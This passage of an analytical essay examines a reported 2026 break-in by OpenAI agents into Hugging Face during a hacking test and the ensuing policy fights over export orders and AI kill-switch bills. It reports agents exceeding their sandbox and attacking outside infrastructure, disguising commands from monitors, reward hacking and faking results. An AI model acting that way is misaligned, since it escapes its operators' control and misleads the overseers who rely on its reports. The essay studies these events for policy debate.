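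Experts also disagree about whether the agents strayed from their assignment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune (2026) that they had only found an aggressive way to complete it. His view fits the first reports better than the later evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which would be odd if they were only trying to pass their tests.

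Another dispute is whether monitoring can be trusted. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, agents had disguised some of their actions by appearing to run one command while running another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the records its monitors see. The two accounts may differ because each side examined different records. The agents did not seem to try to hide their written reasoning, so a monitor that reads it would probably still have caught them. This method would fail, however, if a model learned to hide its reasoning.

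OpenAI also reran the test with the standard instructions and surrounding software of its public products, and found that attacks on infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer. This supports the security explanation, since the same model behaved much better in a better-designed system. As a rough calculation, however, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent had been enough to start the message board.

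Incidents at other companies give the safety explanation some support. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. But nobody knows how many runs passed without incident, and some of the tests may have been as loosely built as OpenAI's. Anthropic, whose models also reached other companies' systems during tests, blamed human error involving an evaluation partner.

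### From "security incident" to "warning shot"

OpenAI first described the event in security terms. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) used the category "Security", called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. It mentioned the need to strengthen alignment last in its list of actions. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned" and called the event a "warning shot" about loss of control.

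People who worry about AI catastrophe had been using that phrase for years to mean a small disaster that foreshadows a larger one. Perrigo (2026) had applied it to this case on July 28 in a TIME article, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. A day after OpenAI adopted the phrase, Muncaster (2026) used it in a security trade press headline, in *OpenAI*. Safety language thus spread from campaigners to the company and then to security professionals.

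The investigation had produced new facts by then, and these were enough to justify the change in wording. The change also suited OpenAI, because a warning to the whole world makes the failure look less like one company's negligence. Some security experts had suspected this kind of motive from the start. Marcus Hutchins, quoted in The National (2026), said that after committing criminal hacking he would have left the press release to lawyers, not a marketing team.

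Newspapers and magazines used both explanations, sometimes in the same article. TIME ran a story on how OpenAI "lost control" of a model, while Axios blamed people in its headline, *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). The Verge titled its article *We're running out of reasons to ignore AI safety*, but the line below the headline urges everyone to take "security" more seriously. Other headlines used the word "rogue", which suggests rebellion or malice. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok.

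American lawmakers mostly treated the incident as a safety problem. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, called the news "extremely alarming" and asked for mandatory independent safety tests and disclosure of incidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two representatives, one from each party, introduced a bill on July 23 that cited the incident and would require a way to throttle AI systems. Casar already wanted to slow AI development, so the incident may have given him a new argument without changing his opinion.

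### The dispute over open models

The incident also revived an argument about *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. During the attack, Hugging Face tried to use closed American models to analyse the intrusion, but they refused because the subject was hacking. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Willison (2026), a software developer, called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms defenders.

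Dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia announced an Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27 to build open tools for cyber defence. Three days earlier, many of them had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. They had an interest in preventing a ban, and by late August Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also argued for openness, but in safety language, saying that "AI safety" would be solved in the open, with AI available to every defender.

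People worried about loss of control drew the opposite lesson. Many people estimate that open models, which no company can recall, are three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the attack. Anthropic did not join the alliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he opposed banning open models but wanted the government to test every model above a certain capability level, open or closed, before release.

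Bruce Schneier, a security expert, combines parts of both explanations. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Foreign Policy, 2026) calls the event a "major security failure" but compares the models to genies that grant a wish in a way the wisher regrets. OpenAI can forbid stealing the answers next time, Schneier argues, but human instructions always leave something out. The article thus accepts much of the safety explanation but rejects its usual remedies. Because capable open models exist, it calls export controls, kill switches and research pauses "futile" and says defenders need the best models available. This argument is stronger against rules that bind one country than against rules on how a company tests its own models, since an open Chinese model does not make OpenAI's sandbox any harder to secure.

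### Two professions at odds

By October the press was covering the disagreement itself. The TIME article *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) described the two communities clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, Ryan Naraine and Costin Raiu, three researchers with a weekly podcast, take the security side. In Security Conversations' *Three Secret AI Civilizations Rose and Fell. Nobody Checked the Logs* (2026), they asked who the people at the well-funded AI safety non-profits were and what security expertise they had. They also proposed replacing the word "agents" with "Python", a programming language, to make "the panic" go away. Swapping the words is a fair test of how much of the alarm comes from vocabulary. Programs that scan networks and try stolen passwords are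 not new, but a programmer writes each step of a Python script, and nobody at OpenAI wrote the steps that led its models to Hugging Face. Unlike a script, the models also recorded a doubt about whether to continue.

According to the notes to Security Conversations' *A Thousand Agents Walk Into Hugging Face* (2026), Raiu thought OpenAI had written its technical report for policymakers and not for the people who have to defend networks against a thousand agents. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the report from the safety side, saying it contains almost none of the models' reasoning and treats the problem as "mostly prosaic".

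The security and safety professions are less uniform than the quarrel suggests. In *OpenAI’s models breached Hugging Face, reward hacking ethics, benchmarking fast16* (2026), their first discussion of the case, the three researchers on Security Conversations asked whether anyone had trained the models not to cheat, which is an alignment question. A commenter on Cotra's essay, which appeared on a forum popular with safety advocates, proposed a security measure, simply unplugging the machines from the internet.

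Safety specialists also judged the incident by a security measure, OpenAI's rating of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 "High", one level below the top rating, "Critical". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who designs sandboxes and also takes alignment seriously, describes how hard it is to persuade colleagues. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, Mickens recalls that as recently as last year some people dismissed work on models that escape as guarding against a "sci-fi eventuality". After the incident, a sizeable minority of security researchers still doubted the companies' announcements. The cynics among them suspected that models had escaped before, and that companies were publicising these escapes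 to prepare to claim they had built human-level AI. Mickens thinks such doubts are reasonable while outsiders cannot check the companies' accounts, which implies that disclosing more would persuade sceptics better than raising more alarm.

In *Securing the Frontier*, Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology wants AI policy to draw on the security profession's decades of experience, including an honest account of what has failed, and to prepare for loss of control without panic. This gives security staff a role in addressing the problem, whereas warning them of extinction mainly appeals to fear. Most are employed to protect one organisation from extortion and data theft, so a danger to humanity competes for their attention with more immediate threats. The advice is sensible, but neither Stifel nor Mickens offers a test of which message is more persuasive.

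### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began with containment. In July it blocked the hacking test, cut research machines off from most outside connections and locked away the weights of the main model. The plan it published in August covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The table separates the main measures into those that restrain or catch a misbehaving model and those that try to change how it behaves.

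| Stage | Containment | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Automated reading of the reasoning of the stronger models whenever they use tools | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely; practice in distrusting unauthorised instructions |
| Testing | Stronger sandboxes, two independent network barriers, AI red teams that attack them | Behaviour tests for models that never leave the company |
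| Response | Staff pause the activity if they can't rule out a severe alarm within 30 minutes | Fixed thresholds for stepping in when a training run shows misaligned behaviour |

Three of the four areas are mostly containment, though that count doesn't show where OpenAI spends its money. Containment is also quicker to build and easier to check, for the same reasons that a website is easier to patch than a trained behaviour. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen and expects to miss some.

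On July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident, and its staff responded as they would to a break-in, removing passwords, closing holes and rebuilding the system. The leaders of the response did not grasp the significance of the message board, although another team had seen an agent using one in May. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories", and it is writing rules on which teams must respond and who may stop a run. This is some of the best evidence in these cases that a label affects what people do, because the security procedure addressed how the agents had got in but not why they were trying to. But haste and poor communication between teams could have produced the same mistake.

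OpenAI also paused some of its work twice. Axios reported on August 18 that the company would stop some reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. The pauses served both security and safety, because they gave engineers time to improve defences and made further training depend on evidence that the models behaved well.

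*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes OpenAI's second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in training and testing its most capable models. A research model had again gained limited internet access, after OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its barriers. Supporters of the safety explanation had predicted that models would keep finding ways out. Security engineers could answer that the machines should never have had a route to the internet. OpenAI then removed all live internet access from its frontier training.

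It also introduced safety cases and a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On June 27, the staff on call found the agents' message board but decided to let the test continue, so the new rules on who must raise an alarm matter more for that mistake than the system's speed.

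## Who may stop a model: the export order of June 2026 and the bills in Congress

In 2026 OpenAI decided when to pause its own models, but a US government order led Anthropic to shut off two of its models. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against hacking. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a stronger model for vetted partners. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users on such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

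Congress had never specified when the government may stop an AI model, and officials relied on an export law. From July, members of Congress proposed laws specifically for stopping models. Sponsors who feared much the same dangers proposed giving the power to different bodies, so the bills are a useful test of how much wording influences law.

### A licence to use a chatbot

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to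 the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic one of these letters on June 12. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes his two legal grounds. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a *deemed export*.

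Both grounds are open to doubt. The military-intelligence rule covers a list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians. Using a model also may not count as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The department itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

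The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the rules already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which programmers write, can be a deemed export. Giving them the object code, which computers run, is not, although a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. According to the essay, there is no good reason to treat distillation more strictly.

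A rule from the end of the Biden administration would have suited the purpose better. It would have put the weights of advanced models on the Commerce Department's control list, but the department rescinded it under Trump in May 2025, a few months after it was issued, because it "stifled American innovation". On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

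### Reasons given and withheld

The Commerce Department did not publish or explain the letter, and the public first heard of the order from Anthropic. Reuters and Bloomberg obtained the text within days. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, but he did not say for what purpose.

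Anthropic described a different concern. According to SC Media, the company said officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable that included asking it to read a program's code and fix the flaws. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Amazon found the method and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally took the finding to Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things.

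The two reasons fit together badly. An American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a Russian officer, so an order that kept out only foreigners would have left much of the danger. The order does fit the law officials had available, since export controls work by keeping things from foreigners. Some observers suspected another motive, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Just Security pointed out that the department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was and what Anthropic had to do about it.

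On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, covering their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Organisations that run and defend American infrastructure could then use the stronger model, while Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Officials could check who was using Mythos but not who was using Fable, which may explain why Mythos returned first. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing it. The withdrawal came a week after the lawsuit, so a court may never rule on whether using a model is an export.

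### Security professionals against a security order

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. By June 16 nearly 150 security leaders had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They included chief executives, heads of corporate security and a former NSA official who was responsible for AI there.

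The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. They said the jailbreak only made Fable review code for security, which is ordinary defensive work that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the downloadable Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could also do. Stamos told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug. Only the Mythos models could turn a discovered flaw into a complete automatic attack. The signatories also thought China's government probably had private models better than the published ones, so shutting off Fable would hurt American defenders more than their opponents.

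They did not object to regulation as such. They asked for rules based on scientific evidence, a democratic process for making them, and restrictions no wider than public safety requires. They also wanted transparent enforcement, with "appropriate time given to remediate" (letter quoted in Defense One, 2026). Lutnick's order failed to meet at least the requests for a democratic process and for transparent enforcement with time to remediate.

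Two critics in SC Media's report found the letter inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, said some signatories were playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, pointed out most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Many signatories also work for companies that sell security products and profit from access to good models. But their claim that other models could do the same work is easy to test and would matter whoever made it.

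Both sides in this dispute used the security framing. Lutnick argued from national security that a powerful tool must not reach the enemy. The signatories argued from cybersecurity that software has flaws with or without the model, and that the people who fix them need the best tools. Computer security had the same conflict over encryption, when governments wanted weaker protection to catch terrorists. An official who sees AI as a security matter may therefore want a model either restricted or released.

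### Securitization without a speech

Securitization requires an audience that accepts a speaker's claim that something threatens survival, and emergency measures that follow from that claim. The June order met the second condition. Lutnick acted in secret three days after Fable's release, without a hearing at which the department had to justify itself. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement that applied to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

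Lutnick told one company that its products endangered national security but told the public nothing, so the public had no chance to accept or reject the claim. He also used an ordinary statute without declaring an emergency, a customer was free to sue, and the order ended within three weeks. He may not have chosen an ordinary statute out of restraint, though. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the president's emergency sanctions powers are an even weaker legal basis, because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials".

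The theory fits better if Jassy was the speaker and the audience was the three officials who heard from him. They were probably receptive, since Anthropic had warned in April about what Mythos could do. The export law already let one department act on its own judgement, so on this reading nobody needed to persuade the public, and opinion polls would not have picked up any persuasion that took place.

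*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that officials can shut down a leading model in the name of national security, but that no clear body of law sets out when they should.

### Five proposals

On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would supply such a framework. Three more proposals followed by December. All five would let somebody stop a model:

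| Bill | Danger named | Who can stop a model | On what evidence | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Commerce secretary | A written finding; warnings from licensed auditors | July version in committee; revised version from one sponsor |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security secretary | A serious incident | Introduced, not passed |
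| Kennedy's bill | An AI emergency | The developer | The developer's judgement | Senate blocked it on September 16 |
| MONITOR Act | Dangers from the most advanced models | A Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | Checks by independent organisations | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security | Commerce secretary | Tests by government staff inside companies | Discussion draft |

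The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed on procedure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three ways a model could cause a catastrophe of the size given in the table. It could give someone weapons help that is "not otherwise publicly available", commit a cyberattack or violent crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. This definition combines the main fears of the security and safety framings.

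Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an *independent verification organisation*, an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

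If this had been law in June, Lutnick would have needed at least a preliminary determination that Fable posed a risk on that scale. The open letter's main claim, that other models gave the same help, would have borne directly on whether Fable met the legal definition. Anthropic could have made that argument at a hearing, and would have had notice and a chance to fix the jailbreak first unless the danger was too urgent. Access might still not have returned sooner, because Lutnick's restriction lasted 18 days and a provisional order could last 45.

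Developers would publish their safety frameworks, redacted audits and a report on each new model, and the department would keep a public register of the larger ones. Reports of critical incidents would go to the department, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, notes that three of the four kinds of incident must be reported even if they cause no harm. Officials would therefore learn of many small failures, such as a model deceiving its developer, but could stop a model only for a very large danger.

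The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order them to do so, in steps that match the severity of the incident. The triggers in the table come from TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), mentions incident reports and the preservation of evidence, but does not mention published reports or a hearing for the developer.

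Lieu's office gave both the Hugging Face break-in and the June order as reasons for the bill, complaining that officials had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable and Mythos. The bill suits the break-in much better, because OpenAI's agents escaped their operators' control, which is one of the bill's triggers. With Fable, the fear was that a person would misuse a working product, and no one had reported any deaths or damage.

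Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted developers to build an emergency switch and keep control of it. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) announced the bill for September 16, and the Senate blocked it that day. No committee can consider a bill in a day, so Kennedy presumably asked for immediate passage by unanimous consent, which one senator can refuse. The defeat is therefore weak evidence of how many senators supported the idea. A developer can use the switch faster than any government, but only if it chooses to, and OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alarm in June.

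The two December proposals go furthest. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, presented the MONITOR Act as part of an "AI safety package" in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the burden of proof would fall on them. Under the FRONTIER and Kill Switch Acts, a model would stay on sale until the government found a reason to stop it.

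The SAFE AI Act, by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it as the strongest of the three main proposals. CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require set levels of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Companies would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. That is the only provision among the five that might help the patients whose records the hospital's agent erased, since the loss of 11,000 files falls far short of a catastrophe. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures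 would not take effect for 18 months.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Meanwhile, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, so the executive branch is putting part of the FRONTIER Act into practice without congressional hearings.

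### When "cybersecurity" stands in for an argument

The legal writers Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) compared the early bills in October. In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, they welcome the activity in Congress but warn that "cybersecurity" can become "a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices". They compare the three bodies that might get control, Homeland Security, private companies, and the Commerce Department with its auditors. Calling the subject cybersecurity doesn't settle which of them to trust with what.

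The June order shows the danger of leaving decisions about AI risk to security experts. "Cybersecurity" sounds like a field in which experts know the right answer, but they disagreed in this case because Fable could help both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. Suppose a large software company uses the model to find a hundred flaws and sends out patches within a week. A small hospital with one technician installs them three months later, and in the meantime an attacker with the same model finds the same flaws. The software company gains from open access, while the hospital bears more of the risk. Security engineers can estimate how many flaws each side will find, but they have no special authority to say whether the hospital should bear that risk for the company's benefit.

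Once an agency has the job, it settles other unanswered questions by habit. An intelligence agency tends to classify its evidence and a standards body tends to publish it, even if Congress never debated which is better for AI. Hansen and Nissenbaum made a similar complaint about deference to experts in computer security.

The warning also applies to the FRONTIER Act, though its sponsors mostly avoid security vocabulary. An auditor would judge whether a developer has reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill states this hard policy choice openly, and Congress would leave it to a private firm that the developer pays. The Commerce Department would license the auditors, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, would report each year on whether they remained independent of the industry. Even so, the term "independent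 verification" could take the place of reasoning about acceptable risk, just as "cybersecurity" can.

The warning has less support as a claim about what has happened in Congress. Lieu and Moran chose a security department, but they argued for their bill mostly by citing rogue systems and catastrophic harm, and they included graduated steps that reflect some thought about costs. An opinion piece in CyberScoop, a security trade publication, criticized the bill. It accepted that the incidents were alarming but argued that so-called kill switches would not solve the problem so simply.

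### A civilian department or a security agency

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors don't want AI policy "buried inside the national security apparatus", a phrase Fidler and Kristoffersen quote. Their main concern is openness. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Republican Erin Houchin said that an escape like the one at OpenAI "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The secrecy of the testing framework that followed Trump's June 2 executive order is a strong example of what they oppose. Leicht's *Locked Down* also describes officials shifting control over AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies.

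A security agency may also have a conflict of interest. The NSA and the Pentagon want to use models that are good at hacking, and an agency that depends on a dangerous ability may be a poor judge of whether anyone should have built it. A commerce department has a conflict too, because its job is to help American companies sell things. These conflicts are why the sponsors call for auditors and court review.

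Richards and Arrington (2026) argue in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that governments now see advanced AI as a strategic national asset rather than as ordinary commercial software, and that this is a reason for independent oversight. Someone who accepts the security framing can therefore oppose leaving that oversight to the security agencies.

The opposing case rests on staff, intelligence and speed. The NSA and Homeland Security's cyber agency, CISA, employ large numbers of people who understand attacks, while CAISI is small and has struggled to keep a director. Only intelligence services can know whether a foreign military is trying to obtain a particular model. An agency that already monitors networks around the clock can respond quickly to an emergency. Some safety campaigners find this persuasive enough to back Homeland Security. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute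 supported Lieu's bill, calling the power to deactivate dangerous systems "a national security necessity". He cited hacking and chemical weapons, but also models that tried to disable their own oversight.

Congress could fix the staff shortage with more funding, and a civilian body can work with the intelligence services, as Britain's AI Security Institute does with GCHQ. The FRONTIER Act could require the commerce secretary to consult the intelligence services, as Lieu's bill already does for the homeland security secretary.

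Secret intelligence is much more useful against a foreign spy than against a model that pursues the wrong goal. The evidence about the Hugging Face attack was in OpenAI's own records, and the outside investigators who read them had no government role. How fast the government can act also depends on access to such records. Lutnick's civilian department needed only three days in June because Amazon had brought it the problem. Neither the NSA nor Homeland Security could have ordered a halt to the Hugging Face attack in time unless OpenAI had told them that its models were responsible. Placing evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would speed up government action more than choosing between two departments.

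### What decided the agency and its powers

In the 2026 cases, whether a measure was about enemies or failing systems did not determine whether a security agency or a civilian one would get the power. The strongest national-security language came with the June order from the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. The AI Kill Switch Act is mainly about loss of control, but it would give the power to Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want AI kept out of the security apparatus, yet the official in charge would be an "Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security".

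Existing law explains the June order better. The Commerce Department acted because Congress had put it in charge of export controls, and Lutnick probably wrote about Chinese and Russian military intelligence because one of the rules he used applies only when there is such a risk. The law also shaped the remedy, since an official using export controls can restrict a model only by restricting foreigners' access to it.

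Committee jurisdiction and existing offices explain much of the rest. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act had placed oversight in CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and CAISI was already in the Commerce Department. The July bill formally covers frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". The House sent it first to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and two committees with authority over commerce would receive the yearly reports on auditors. Lieu and Moran wrote their bill as an amendment to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, according to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer said that the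 SAFE AI Act's sponsors were working "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction".

Committee jurisdiction may itself depend on framing, because sponsors choose which law to amend. A sponsor who thinks of AI as a security threat may choose the Homeland Security Act for that reason. Drafting notes, or an early draft that named a different department, could show whether the security framing or the choice of law came first, but nobody has published any.

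Schiff's two bills suggest that a legislator chooses wording to suit existing law. In July Schiff and Republican colleagues proposed letting AI companies coordinate to delay or limit the release of risky models to reduce "AI security risks". Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) lists the NSA's AI Security Center and CAISI among the bodies through which companies could coordinate, and says the bill is modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the 2015 law that encourages companies to report attacks. In December Schiff called the licensing proposal a safety measure. It responds to a similar fear but had no cybersecurity law to copy.

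That comparison is weak evidence that the word "security" attracts Republicans. The July bill had several Republican sponsors and the MONITOR Act has none, but the July bill would only permit companies to cooperate, whereas the MONITOR Act would stop them from selling without approval. The FRONTIER Act is a better guide, since it used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk and had three Republican sponsors in July. The revised version has none, although Trahan is still talking to Obernolte. One important change is that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as safety groups had asked in a September letter published by ARI (2026). The July version would have prevented states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, and Obernolte's announcement had praised that uniform standard. Obernolte may have other reasons for staying off the bill, but the safety vocabulary is an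 unlikely one, since he had already accepted it.

Wording would matter more if the FRONTIER Act became law. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model *on the ground of* imminent catastrophic risk, which seems to leave other grounds open. A secretary who wanted to avoid that procedure could describe the same hacking ability as something that Chinese military intelligence might obtain, and send another confidential export letter. The developer's right to notice, a hearing and published rules would then depend on how the secretary described the danger.
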